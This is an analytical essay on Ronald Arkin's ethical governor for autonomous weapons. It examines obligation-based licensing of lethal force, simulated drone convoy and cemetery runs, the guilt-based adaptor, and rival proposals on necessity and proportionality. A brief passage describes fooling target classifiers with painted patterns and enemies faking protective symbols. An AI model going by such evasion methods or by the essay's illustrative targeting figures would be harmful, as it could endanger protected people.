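The robot also behaves differently after each kind of refusal. After a prohibition, the algorithm has it report and replan. When no obligation applies, the robot only continues the mission, with a general status report at the end of the cycle. According to the accompanying text, however, the planning software is notified in either case of which constraints were not satisfied. At the bridge, a commander would probably want to hear promptly that the robot had let an enemy carrier pass only because no order mentioned it.

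In the last step, the program searches for a weapon and release position, starting with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries the release positions that would work, rejects any that break a prohibition, and keeps the remaining one with the lowest estimated harm. If that harm is still too high, it tries a less effective weapon. The team's first version of the main algorithm went straight from this search to "Engage target", although the search routine could report failure and, according to the text, the governor would then block the attack. The algorithm in the later overview includes an explicit instruction not to engage if the robot cannot achieve proportionality.

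An obligating constraint in this design is much weaker than an order that a robot must carry out. The governor acts on it only after the controller has proposed an attack, and a prohibition or a failed search can still stop the robot. Changing "must" to "may" in the text of a rule would not change the robot's behavior if the governor still treated the rule the same way.

### Where military necessity comes in

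The governor uses military necessity in three places. In step 1, it is one of the conditions for running the algorithm at all. The obligations are also meant to establish it. Arkin and colleagues write that a permissible attack should also be "obligatory in the context of the mission (military necessity)". Finally, each target has a necessity score from 1 to 5, which determines how much collateral damage the robot may cause.

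The first two uses overlap. If a true obligation shows that an attack is necessary, step 1 adds nothing. If necessity in step 1 is a separate judgment, the algorithm has no way to make it and treats necessity as an input, like authorization. A commander could conceivably withdraw the necessity input for a whole mission, for instance after a ceasefire, and the robot would then stop before evaluating any constraints.

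The score measures how important a target is once there is a reason to attack it, so a high score does not replace an obligation. If the carrier at the bridge were the enemy's most valuable vehicle but no order covered it, the robot would stop at step 4, before the search that uses the score.

### The convoy run

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. A simulated fixed-wing drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 guided bombs followed a set flight path over an area with two kill zones. It could engage gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside the zones. The team set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy target the drone had confidently identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain.

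In the second kill zone, the drone detected an enemy convoy with a hospital nearby to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The controller proposed an attack. The governor found that no prohibition applied, then found one obligation that did: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." It then searched for a weapon and a release position.

The team's made-up weapon data gave a GBU-12 bomb a 90% chance of destroying a convoy of two to four vehicles, and a Hellfire missile a 20% chance. But the bomb could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, compared with 20 feet for the missile. The program rejected release positions from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital, which was prohibited, or the apartment building, which would have caused too much collateral damage. It found a position that spared both buildings but might still kill anyone in the taxi.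 Limited civilian harm was acceptable at that necessity score, so the governor allowed the attack.

In this run, the licensing condition was met but contributed little to the difficult part of the decision. The obligation specified only a class of targets. The governor accounted for the hospital and the taxi through the prohibitions and the search. A governor without a licensing condition could also use these, and would have allowed the same attack.

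The obligating constraint also differs from the mission description, which authorizes the drone to engage convoys. Such an authorization would normally mean that the drone may attack them, but the constraint requires it to. Arkin's team does not explain how the authorization became an obligation. A programmer who turned every authorization in a set of ROE into an obligation would defeat the licensing condition, just as misreading "weapons free" as an order would.

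### The cemetery run and the missing case

In the other published run, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in the first kill zone. Arkin and colleagues based the scene loosely on a real event, and they counted the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The controller proposed an attack. The evidence included statements that the soldiers were inside the zone, that the drone had identified them and that they were near a cultural landmark. These facts triggered the prohibition on attacking cultural property, so the governor blocked the attack and sent the reason to the planning software.

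A prohibition stopped this attack before the algorithm reached the obligations, so a governor with the same prohibitions and no obligations would also have blocked it. In the other run, the robot was permitted to fire. Neither run tests the case that distinguishes Arkin's design, in which an attack is neither prohibited nor required.

The final project report also does not describe a run in which a robot held its fire for lack of an obligation, though the team may have tried one. In the report, Arkin mentions "a variety of situations" and lists videos of the governor, its operator interface and two related components. For further scenarios, the later overview refers readers to Arkin's 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Systems*.

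Someone could easily simulate this case by switching the convoy rule to inactive and rerunning the mission with nothing else changed. If no other obligation covered the convoy, the algorithm would have the drone fly on without attacking. This would mostly check for programming errors, because the logic already determines the outcome. It would be more informative to have officers write the obligations for a realistic mission and then count how often the robot met a lawful target that those obligations did not cover. The officers might respond to such gaps by writing very broad rules.

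### Guilt and later uses of the design

Arkin's team later added an ethical adaptor, which can withhold permission to fire even when an obligation is true. The adaptor keeps a running number that the team calls guilt, though the team does not suggest that the robot feels anything. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted. Guilt rises with friendly and civilian casualties, and with harm beyond what the target's necessity score allowed. It can also rise when people criticize the robot's conduct, and it does not fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

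As a robot's guilt value rises, it loses its weapons one class at a time, starting with the most destructive. In a simulated patrol, a robotic helicopter dropped a guided bomb after predicting no civilian deaths and no serious damage to buildings. Ground forces then found that the bomb had killed two noncombatants, and the robot detected heavy damage to a civilian building, so its guilt value rose. If the value reaches a maximum, which the team set at 100 for this patrol, a robot loses all its weapons until people have reviewed the mission, though it can still do reconnaissance. The team used arbitrary weights and thresholds and intended the patrol only as a proof of concept.

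With the adaptor in place, satisfying the original formula is no longer sufficient for the robot to fire. An obligation is still necessary, but the robot's guilt value must also be below the maximum. In the bridge case, the robot could let an enemy boat through because of a mistake it made earlier in the mission, even if it had identified the boat correctly and no civilians were near.

Arkin and colleagues also suggest using the governor and the adaptor in homes and healthcare. They think ordinary predicate logic is enough for war, because the law and the ROE are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. For healthcare they would prefer deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission. Obligations would probably also have to work differently there, because a care robot with a duty to call a nurse when a patient falls should do so even if its controller hasn't proposed it.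 The military governor doesn't need to start actions, because it uses obligations only to decide whether an attack may go ahead.

More recent work funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reuses the example of the convoy, hospital, apartment building and taxi. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes rating autonomous weapons by simulating many variants of a mission. The rating includes a number for legal compliance, where 0 means that the proposed use is illegal and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum. It can also include a letter for ethical capabilities beyond the law, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm or acting with honor.

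The paper does not repeat the Obligated Lethality Requirement, and none of its sample letters stands for such a requirement. It defines military necessity much as Arkin's deskbook does, so a robot that fired on the carrier without orders could apparently still meet the legal minimum, unless the ROE prohibited the attack. The proposed simulator could include such a case by generating variants of the convoy mission in which no rule requires the attack.

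## Why demand a duty to fire, and not a permission or the absence of a ban?

Arkin could have used a milder rule to keep the bridge robot from shooting at the enemy carrier. The rule could require only express permission to attack, and the robot would still hold its fire if nobody had permitted attacks on carriers. The two rules give different results only for targets that the robot has permission but no order to attack, so the case for Arkin's stricter rule depends on those targets.

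### Two kinds of permission

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, distinguishes two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if a rule expressly allows it. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of rules that expressly let people have cats or not have them, but don't mention bobcats. Under these rules, having a cat is strongly permitted, while having a bobcat is only weakly permitted.

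Von Wright himself left open whether the second kind should be called permission. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), he treats "ought" and "must not" as interchangeable, since a ban on firing is a duty to refrain from firing. He does not decide whether "may" means only that there is no "must not", so he gives permission its own symbol. Most researchers now accept both kinds.

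An act is weakly permitted if no rule prohibits it, and strongly permitted only if at least one rule allows it. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) adds that, in a consistent set of rules, whatever is strongly permitted is also weakly permitted. By a standard principle, whatever is obligatory in such a set is weakly permitted too. This principle does not make an obligatory act strongly permitted, but an officer who orders an attack has plainly also allowed it, so an order can count here as a strong permission.

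Suppose the commander at the bridge has ordered the robot to destroy enemy boats, has permitted it to attack enemy trucks, and has not mentioned carriers. If no prohibition applies, the three designs give these results.

| Design | Boat (attack required) | Truck (attack expressly allowed) | Carrier (not mentioned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire unless forbidden | May fire | May fire | May fire |
| Fire only if expressly allowed | May fire | May fire | May not fire |
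| Fire only if required | May fire | May not fire | May not fire |

Arkin's rule has the odd consequence that every attack the robot could propose is either required or forbidden. In ordinary deontic logic, if firing is obligatory, it is permitted. Arkin adds the converse for lethal force, that if firing is permitted, it is obligatory. Permission and obligation are then equivalent, which leaves no optional attacks. Human soldiers, by contrast, spend much of a war facing targets that they may attack but may also let pass.

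### Arkin's reasons

Arkin deliberately chose "obligated" over "permissive" as the condition for lethal force. Planners cannot foresee everything a robot will meet, and he wanted it to hold its fire in situations their rules did not cover. He also wanted to establish who was responsible for an attack. If every attack has to satisfy a mission rule that a person wrote and an operator accepted, investigators can trace the attack to those people.

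Both are good reasons for rejecting weak permission. If a robot with only prohibitions destroyed the carrier, investigators could find the people who built the robot, sent it out and wrote its prohibitions, but they would find no one who had decided that it should attack carriers.

But neither reason counts against strong permission. When the rules are silent, a robot that needs express permission is just as cautious as one that needs a duty, and someone has to give the permission. Von Wright counts the authority, the agent who issues the norm, among the six parts of every command, permission or prohibition. An officer who wrote "may attack trucks" is as easy to identify as one who wrote "must attack boats".

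To justify requiring an obligation rather than a permission, Arkin needs a further argument about how officers write the two kinds of rule. The most plausible one is that they write permissions broadly. Rules of engagement (ROE) for human troops can allow attacks on a whole enemy force because commanders expect the troops to judge which attacks are worth making. A robot given the same permissions could make any of those attacks without that judgment. An order to attack something usually reflects a decision that the attack is worth the ammunition and the risk, so limiting a robot to ordered attacks provides some of the missing judgment.

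### Minimally just AI

A rival proposal keeps only the prohibitions. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call it minimally just AI, or MinAI. A person chooses the target, and the weapon aborts the strike if it unexpectedly detects something protected in the target area, such as a Red Cross symbol, a listed hospital or a signal of surrender. They describe MinAI as an "elementary suppressor of human-generated lethal action". The constraints are few and hard-coded, so the weapon has little to interpret.

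Galliott and Scholz contrast this with "maximally-just" systems, which would reason about everything ethically permissible, including proportionality and the rules of engagement. They regard Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of such a system. They object that more elaborate reasoning creates more chances of a fatal error, especially when the machine has to settle conflicts between interests. In 2018 they also considered such systems a distant goal. That objection is weaker now that AI has advanced a great deal, but even with better reasoning, officers would still have to write the mission rules that Arkin's design needs.

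MinAI is less permissive than its lack of a licensing condition suggests, because a person has already picked the target before the weapon is launched. That decision supplies the positive reason for the attack, so a missile would not strike the carrier unless a person had selected it. But if an engineer fitted the same suppressor to a robot that finds its own targets, the robot could attack any target that its software identified and its short list of prohibitions did not cover.

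The constraints that Galliott and Scholz describe concern protected symbols and places, surrender, and people or sites out of the fight. That list may be too short even for the cases that motivate the proposal, such as a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. A passenger train need not display any protective symbol, so the weapon would need a further constraint to recognize the danger. A licensing condition would not help, because the order to destroy the bridge would satisfy it.

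Enemies could also exploit the prohibitions by painting a red cross on an armored vehicle. Galliott and Scholz answer that the weapon reacts only to protected objects that the planners did not expect, so people who had already discovered the deception could still order the strike. They also consider the reverse trick, altering a protective symbol so that software no longer recognizes it. In one experiment they describe, painted patterns made a classifier read stop signs as speed limit signs every time, but in a second, standard detectors recognized the altered signs without error. If such a trick worked on a hospital's red cross, it would defeat a prohibition that relied on the symbol. Under a licensing condition, the bridge robot would still spare the hospital, because its orders cover only boats and bridging equipment.

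Galliott and Scholz concede that a maximally just system has one advantage. It could ensure ethically obligatory lethal action even when engineers had not foreseen the need for it. Arkin's governor does not offer this advantage, because it cannot start an attack and applies only the obligations that people have loaded into it. A machine that worked out new obligations for itself would give up much of the protection that Arkin wanted the licensing condition to provide.

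### A month at the bridge

An example with invented numbers can show what each design prevents and what it gives up. Suppose that over a month the bridge robot's controller proposes 300 attacks that appear to violate none of the loaded prohibitions. Investigators later establish what the targets really were.

- In 100 cases the robot had identified an enemy boat or bridging equipment, which its orders require it to destroy. It was right in 97 cases, and in 3 the target was a fishing boat.
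- In 80 cases it had identified an enemy truck, which its commander has allowed it to attack. It was right in 76 cases, and in 4 the truck was civilian.
- In 120 cases the target was something that no order or permission mentioned. Of these, 90 were lawful targets, such as carriers. The other 30 were people or things that the robot should have spared, such as farm machinery that it took for artillery, or villagers stripping parts from a wreck.

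The robot's error rate is highest in the cases its planners did not foresee, because they did not test it on them. They tested it on boats, and probably on trucks, but nobody checked whether it could tell a seed drill from a gun.

| Design | Attacks | On lawful targets | On people or things it should have spared | Lawful targets left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire unless forbidden | 300 | 263 | 37 | 0 |
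| Fire only if expressly allowed | 180 | 173 | 7 | 90 |
| Fire only if required | 100 | 97 | 3 | 166 |
| Fire only if required, with a broad order added | 285 | 253 | 32 | 10 |

Requiring express permission prevents 30 wrongful attacks, but the robot gives up 90 lawful ones, or 3 for each wrongful one prevented. Requiring an obligation to fire prevents 4 more wrongful attacks, but the robot gives up another 76 lawful ones, or 19 for each additional wrongful one prevented.

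Whether either exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrongful attack is compared with a missed lawful one. Let *q* be the share of mistakes in a group of proposed attacks, *H* the harm of a wrongful attack and *V* the value of a lawful one. Blocking the whole group is better when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*V*, or when *H*/*V* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*. For the unforeseen targets *q* is 0.25, so blocking them is better if a wrongful attack is more than 3 times as bad as a missed lawful one. For the trucks *q* is 0.05, so a wrongful attack would have to be more than 19 times as bad.

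Many people would accept both exchanges. An army could reasonably think that a farmer's death matters far more than one truck's escape. But *V* is not always small. If one of the 90 spared carriers brings up the troops who overrun the bridge, the missed attack may lead to more deaths than several of the mistakes. Some of the 90 attacks, though, would only have revealed the robot's position, and its side loses nothing by forgoing them.

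In the table's last row, the commander responds to reports of escaping vehicles by adding an order to attack all enemy vehicles. That order covers the trucks and also 105 of the 120 unforeseen targets, because the robot has classified them, often wrongly, as enemy vehicles. Wrongful attacks rise from 3 to 32. The robot still has a licensing condition and fires only when a rule requires it, yet it makes more than four times as many wrongful attacks as the robot that needed only a narrow permission.

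In this example, the breadth of the rules affects the outcome more than the choice between "may" and "must". But if robots misidentified trucks as often as they misidentify unforeseen targets, changing "may" to "must" would matter much more.

### Does anyone have a duty to kill?

A lawyer could object that Arkin's condition calls for a kind of rule that hardly exists, since rules of engagement rarely require soldiers to kill anyone. If Hayashi is right that military necessity imposes no obligations, it does not provide such a rule either.

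Arkin can reply that the duty comes from orders. A human crew that has orders to destroy enemy boats but lets them cross the river unopposed has failed in its duty. But this is a duty to produce a result, and killing is at most a means to it. If the enemy sailors all swim ashore after their boats sink, the crew has still fully carried out its orders.

On a strict reading, an order requires lethal force only when nothing else would achieve the result. If the robot could stop a boat by dropping a barrier across the channel, it would have no obligation to shoot. This reading would give Arkin a limit close to the one that the ICRC finds in military necessity, but his prototype doesn't use it. The governor checks whether the target belongs to a listed class in a listed area, but not whether there was a gentler way to carry out the order. An "obligation" in the software therefore means little more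 than that the target is on the mission's list, which an express permission could also establish.

Some people would object on moral grounds that nobody can have a duty to kill, and that a machine cannot have duties. These objections don't defeat the design, because the program only evaluates whether a statement is true. They are better objections to the word "must", which a state could change to "may" without changing what the robot does.

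### Orders that leave a choice

An order can also bind a robot without requiring it to fire at any particular moment. Von Wright gives the example of a stranger who must report to the police within a week of entering a country, but can comply today or tomorrow. Suppose the robot has orders to sink a moored barge before dawn. At midnight the order is in force, but it does not require the robot to fire then. A strict program would detect no obligation to fire until the last moment when the robot could still succeed, and by then a civilian boat might be in the way.

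A similar gap appears when several robots share an order. Von Wright imagines a captain who tells the passengers of an overloaded boat to see to it that one of them leaves. In von Wright's analysis, the captain addresses the order to the passengers as a group, and no single passenger has a duty to get off. Likewise, if a commander orders three robots to destroy one enemy boat, no single robot has a duty to fire until somebody assigns the target. If a program gave each robot the group's duty, all three might fire at once.

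Choices of weapon raise the same problem. In ordinary speech, permission to eat an apple or a banana lets a person choose either. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* defends a cautious version, in which a person may take an option only if no rule forbids it. A robot with permission to use its gun or its missile could then use the gun, and could also use the missile unless that would endanger a hospital. An obligation to use the gun or the missile differs because it does not require either one in particular.

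Arkin's governor avoids most of these difficulties because it tests the target against the obligations before it searches for a weapon and firing position. This requires it to treat "an order requires the destruction of this target" as though it meant "an order requires this attack now". Permissions don't require this step, since permission to sink the barge before dawn already covers a shot at midnight.

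### Restraint and conflicting rules

In Arkin's design, a duty to attack leaves more room for mercy and good sense than it seems to, because the controller can decline to propose an attack. Without that option, a robot ordered to destroy boats would have to attack even one that an experienced commander would let go, perhaps to find out where it lands.

How much restraint this allows depends on the controller. With the setting Arkin's team used in its simulation, the drone attacks every listed target it confidently identifies unless another check stops it. A more selective controller could pass up lawful targets, but each time the robot would be departing from its obligation to fire. If the order only permitted it to fire, the robot could hold back without disobeying.

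Obligations can also conflict with prohibitions. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) discusses a park with one rule that bans vehicles and another that requires them to enter in an emergency. In defeasible logic, one rule defeats another only if somebody has specified which is stronger. If nobody has, a program using this logic cannot conclude that an ambulance must enter or that it must stay out. It counts both as weakly permitted, because it cannot establish that either is prohibited.

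That result would be alarming in an armed robot. One order might require the robot to destroy enemy boats while another forbids it to fire toward a village on the far bank. If a boat appears in front of the village, the orders conflict. A robot that used this logic without ranking the orders, and could fire whenever it failed to prove a prohibition, would be free to shoot because of that conflict. Arkin's formula avoids this because any applicable prohibition blocks the attack, whatever the obligations require.

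The robot then behaves safely, but its orders still contradict each other. It has a duty to fire on the boat and a duty not to, so it will breach one whatever it does. The standard principle that obligatory acts are permitted fails here, because the attack is both obligatory and forbidden. If the commander had only permitted attacks on boats, somebody would still have to decide whether the permission was meant as an exception to the ban. But a robot that obeyed the ban would breach no order, because nobody has to use a permission.

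### Would express permission do as well?

Civilian licensing already uses strong permission. Governatori and colleagues take an example from Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which prohibits people from engaging in credit activities without a licence. They represent this as a general prohibition and a stronger rule that permits the activity for anyone who holds a licence. An authority must grant the licence to lift the ban, but the licence does not oblige its holder to lend money.

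They also show what can go wrong when a programmer writes a permission as an obligation. Their example is a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, except where a sign permits them. If the programmer encodes the exception as an obligation that overrides the ban, the program requires every driver who reaches the sign to make a U-turn. Arkin's team made much the same substitution with its convoy rule. The mistake is harmless while the governor only restrains the robot. But if another engineer later reused the database in a system that acted on its obligations, that system would attack every convoy it could.

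Express permissions carry their own risk because, in the logic that Governatori and colleagues describe, a permission can defeat a prohibition. Lawmakers often write permissions for that purpose. A robot's permission to attack boats must lift only the default ban on firing, never the rule that protects a crew that has surrendered. A programmer who used this logic would have to rank every prohibition from the law of war above every permission. The alternative is to keep Arkin's formula and replace its obligations with permissions.

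The second option would take almost no work, because the two designs can run on the same program and differ only in what officers put into it. However, standard deontic logic would be unsuitable, because its usual semantics cannot separate strong from weak permission, as *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* points out. A robot that relied on it could not distinguish the trucks its commander had allowed it to attack from the carriers nobody had mentioned.

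Strong permission thus protects against gaps in the orders just as well as Arkin's rule does. It protects less well against careless permissions, provided that officers are more careful when they write "must". Nobody has shown that they are, and the convoy constraint suggests that people under pressure to make a robot useful will turn permissions into obligations. A state could get most of the benefit more honestly by writing a separate, narrow list of permissions for its robots instead of giving them the ROE it wrote for its soldiers.

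### Defending people when no rule foresaw the attack

The hardest case for both kinds of licensing is an attack on other people that the planners did not anticipate. Suppose the enemy carrier stops on the road and begins machine-gunning refugees at a ford. The bridge robot has a clear shot, and no prohibition applies. A robot that may fire unless forbidden could save many of them. Under Arkin's rule the robot may not fire, because its orders concern boats and bridging equipment, and a robot that needs express permission may not fire either.

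The usual argument for caution is weak here, because the robot can see the gun firing and the people falling, so it is much less likely to be mistaken about the threat than about a vehicle parked in a field. Most people would think a human crew in the same position ought to fire.

Planners could add a standing rule about defending others, which Arkin's design would need to be an obligation. A general duty to protect people under attack could draw the robot into every exchange of fire within range, including those where its own side was shooting at lawful targets. A permission would let the controller, or a person supervising it, decide when to step in. Either rule would need a narrow trigger. If it covered anyone who appeared to intend an attack, it could repeat the Fallujah problem, in which troops treated openly carrying a weapon as hostile intent. A rule limited to weapons firing on people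 who are not fighting would cover the refugees at the ford and exclude a man walking past with a rifle, but it would come too late for the first people the carrier hit.

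## Who can judge that force is necessary?

The commander at the bridge ordered the robot to destroy enemy boats because he expected the enemy to cross the river. Suppose the crossing fails, but two boats are still on the water that evening. One is bringing troops toward the robot's bank, and the other is heading back with only its crew. The order covers both. Sinking the boat carrying troops may save the bridge, but sinking the other may achieve little beyond killing its crew.

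When the commander wrote the order, he judged in advance that boats were worth attacking. Deciding whether to sink this boat this evening requires an on-the-spot judgment, because it depends on facts the commander did not have. Arkin's prototype relies on people for the advance judgment and does not attempt the on-the-spot one. Arkin listed assessing military necessity in the field among the problems still to be solved.

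### The necessity score

In Arkin's prototype, people give each target a necessity score from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and a table converts that score into a limit on collateral damage.

| Necessity score | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
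| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical, and the table gives no casualty figures for "low", "medium" or "high".

In the simulated convoy run, the team set the score at 2 because it knew of no high-priority targets in the area. Suppose that every effective position for the bomb would damage the apartment building, and that the program rates this as high collateral damage. At a score of 2, the table forbids the bomb, so the program tries the much less effective Hellfire missile. At a score of 5, the drone may drop the bomb beside a building full of people. The convoy and the building are the same in both cases, and only the number that someone entered has changed. (The hospital stays protected at any score, because a separate prohibition covers it.)

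Raising the score from 2 to 5 would have made no difference in the team's published run. The program searches for the least harmful position before it checks the table, and the position it found was already acceptable at a score of 2.

The table never forbids an attack that harms no civilians. If nobody else is on the river, the robot may sink the empty boat even at a score of 1. The scale has no value for a target that is lawful and covered by orders but no longer worth attacking. An officer's choice between scores of 3 and 4 also makes no difference.

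*AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023) similarly proposes a "price tag" of acceptable collateral damage for types of military hardware. The article also suggests keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians, or using them for strikes that a commander has already judged proportionate. It concludes that, together, these methods would let such weapons perform most key tasks in conventional warfare. The price tags are meant for wars of attrition, where one enemy tank may be worth about as much as the next. They would work less well at the bridge, where a boat's value drops sharply once the crossing has failed.

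### Human Rights Watch and Schmitt

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch argues that robots could not judge necessity on the spot, and calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons partly for that reason. It regards necessity as a subjective judgment that depends on the context and on a commander's values. Its example is a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The intruder may have been knocked over by the blast, or may be faking an injury. He may be slightly wounded, in which case guards could detain him if they moved quickly, or he may be too badly hurt to threaten anyone. A sentry that cannot distinguish these cases might shoot him again unnecessarily.

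A licensing condition would not protect the intruder, because an order to stop intruders still applies to him after he falls. Arkin's governor would protect him only if its sensors classified him as wounded or surrendering, and Human Rights Watch doubts they could do that.

Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, replies that Human Rights Watch has mistaken a principle underlying the whole law of war for a separate rule. A military objective must already offer some military advantage, so a separate test of necessity would add nothing. If a strike offers no advantage and harms civilians, it breaks the proportionality rule. He concludes that necessity has "no independent valence" in assessing these weapons. The sentry example partly supports him, since Human Rights Watch itself notes that the Geneva Conventions expressly prohibit attacks on wounded or surrendering troops.

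Schmitt's argument works better for boats than for people, because the treaty definition he relies on covers attacks on objects, not on soldiers. If the intruder is a slightly wounded enemy soldier who has not surrendered, the law may still allow the sentry to shoot him. The ICRC's experts disagreed about whether the sentry must try to capture him instead.

Even if Schmitt is right about the law, somebody still has to judge the military advantage, which he stresses varies greatly. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings more advantage than destroying one far from the front, and a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. In 2013 he thought machines were unlikely to be able to make robust assessments of this kind soon. He and Human Rights Watch therefore agreed about much of the technical problem but disagreed about whether people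 could solve enough of it beforehand.

US forces already use a standard method to estimate civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the nearby buildings and the people likely to be in them. The higher the estimate, the more senior the officer who must approve the attack, and that officer weighs the harm against the military advantage. Schmitt suggests that a commander could similarly set a limit, before the mission, on the collateral damage an autonomous weapon may cause when attacking a tank. The limit would have to be very conservative, and operators would have to be able to adjust it as the fighting changed. Later software might raise the limit for a concentration of tanks, or change it according to whether a tank was heading toward the front or away from it.

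Such adjustments would give the robot a small part of the on-the-spot judgment, but they could easily cause errors. A rule that lowered a boat's value when it turned back would spare the empty boat at the bridge, but also a boat going back to collect a second wave of troops. To distinguish the two, the robot would need information about whether the enemy had abandoned the crossing.

Human Rights Watch also argued that nobody could program a robot in advance for the endless variety of situations it might face. That objection is now much weaker, because language models can respond to situations that no programmer listed. Whether they judge those situations well is a separate question, which researchers have begun to partly test.

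### Do robots have less need to kill?

Human Rights Watch quotes Krishnan's warning that autonomous weapons could prove so superior that using them becomes a military necessity. Wood, by contrast, argues in *The Problem with Killer Robots* that if these weapons are as good as their supporters claim, the principle of necessity forbids making them lethal.

Wood grants, for the sake of argument, everything that Arkin and other supporters predict. The robot aims better than any soldier, processes information faster, and can move closer to a target because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. Armies normally win by inflicting casualties, but in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, dead or alive. A robot this capable could put soldiers out of action by shooting them in the legs or lower torso, so killing them would add suffering without bringing victory closer.

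The legal part of the argument depends on treating the robot as a weapon, not a soldier. Additional Protocol I bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Wood accepts that the treaties he cites do not require a human soldier to aim for an enemy's legs. But he thinks that designing a weapon to kill breaks the ban if a version that only disabled people would work equally well. The protocol also requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Wood concludes that they must first show both that lethality brings a military advantage and that the machine has to make the lethal decision without a person.

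He concedes that necessity is no objection to lethal robots if they fight better than non-lethal ones. There is some reason to think they would, since a wounded enemy may still shoot back. That danger can be acceptable for a robot, but the infantry or refugees beside it would share it. Wounding shots can also kill, as Wood acknowledges, particularly where medical help is far away.

It is also doubtful that an aiming point belongs to the "nature" of a weapon. The St Petersburg Declaration condemned weapons that make death inevitable, and an ordinary rifle bullet does not, even when a robot aims it at the chest. Wood treats the aiming software as part of the weapon, but a critic could call it a targeting decision that people made in advance, and the rules on attacking enemy soldiers are too permissive to support Wood's argument.

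Wood considers the objection that soldiers may attack enemy combatants simply because they are combatants. He answers that an attack must still serve a military purpose, and that in any case his argument concerns the law on weapons. Lawyers who think necessity adds no separate test to each attack would reject the first point.

Another critic might want robots to use the minimum force necessary, which would usually be non-lethal but could include killing when nothing else would work. Wood admits that this position is easier to defend in theory. But he argues that in practice, working out the least harmful option during a fight is extremely hard, and robots cannot make the moral part of that judgment. Until that changes, he would make autonomous weapons non-lethal.

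Missiles raise a more practical problem, since nobody can fire a Hellfire non-lethally. Wood would require a person's permission before the drone uses lethal force. If there is too little time to request permission for each shot, the person could give blanket permission for whatever force the drone determines is appropriate. He adds that a Hellfire costs roughly $117,000 while a rifle round costs cents, so small drones with light guns might be more useful anyway.

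The blanket permission undermines his reply about minimum force. A drone that has it must decide for itself when killing is necessary, and Wood thinks robots cannot make that judgment. His proposal is more convincing if a person approves each lethal attack, though the drone would then lose some of its speed.

### Numbers for advantage and harm

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, try to make such judgments computable. They start from NATO's targeting procedure and describe a system that generates possible attacks, predicts their results, and gives each result one number for military advantage and another for the welfare of civilians. It then multiplies each number by the probability of that result and adds up the products:

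expected advantage = sum of (probability of a result × advantage if it happens)

An attack must pass five tests.

- No other available attack offers the same advantage with less harm to civilians.
- The harm is not excessive compared with the advantage.
- No other attack has a better ratio of advantage to harm.
- The attack meets the commander's minimum requirements.
- The weapon and its use comply with the relevant treaties.

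The commander's minimum can rule out an attack that is proportionate and does little harm but achieves too little to be worthwhile. Arkin's table includes no such minimum. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of sinking a boat, and the commander has set a minimum expected advantage of 5. If the boat is loaded and sinking it is worth 10, the expected advantage is 8 and the robot may fire. If the boat is empty and sinking it is worth 2, the expected advantage is 1.6 and the robot must not fire, even if no civilian is near.

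But the minimum does not replace Arkin's licensing condition. If destroying the enemy carrier were worth 10, the same robot could fire on it without an order to attack carriers.

The robot also needs a value for each boat, 10 for one and 2 for the other. Zurek and colleagues accept that the main difficulty lies in these valuations, not in the tests that use them. They suggest that people could write a formula for each value, or label many example results and train a program to predict the labels. Either way, people make their judgments before the mission, but a trained program would apply those judgments to boats that no person had valued individually. Zurek and colleagues leave open whether this counts as human control.

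Their proportionality formula also appears to contain a mistake. It passes an attack only if the advantage is no greater than a fixed multiple of a civilian welfare value, which falls as harm rises. If the welfare value is 2 and the multiple is 3, an attack with an advantage of 5 passes, but one that does the same harm and has an advantage of 10 fails. A robot built from the published formula could therefore reject an attack because its advantage is too large. The written description gives the sensible rule that harm must not be excessive in relation to the advantage.

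Arkin and colleagues propose rating autonomous weapons by readiness levels, which combine the ethical difficulty of a type of mission, the weapon's ethical capabilities, and its behavior in simulation. Evaluators would score the difficulty and capabilities before running any simulation. They would start with the claim that the weapon acts ethically and break it into claims small enough to check against simulation data, such as what the weapon sensed and how it reasoned about an engagement.

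A military lawyer defines the minimum for legal compliance, so people would again make the central judgment in advance. Arkin and colleagues describe the method but report no test results. If every convoy in the simulator is worth attacking, a weapon could score well without recognizing when an attack is pointless. Evaluators would need to include missions in which the convoy is a lawful target and orders permit the attack, but destroying it no longer serves any purpose.

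### Testing language models on targeting law

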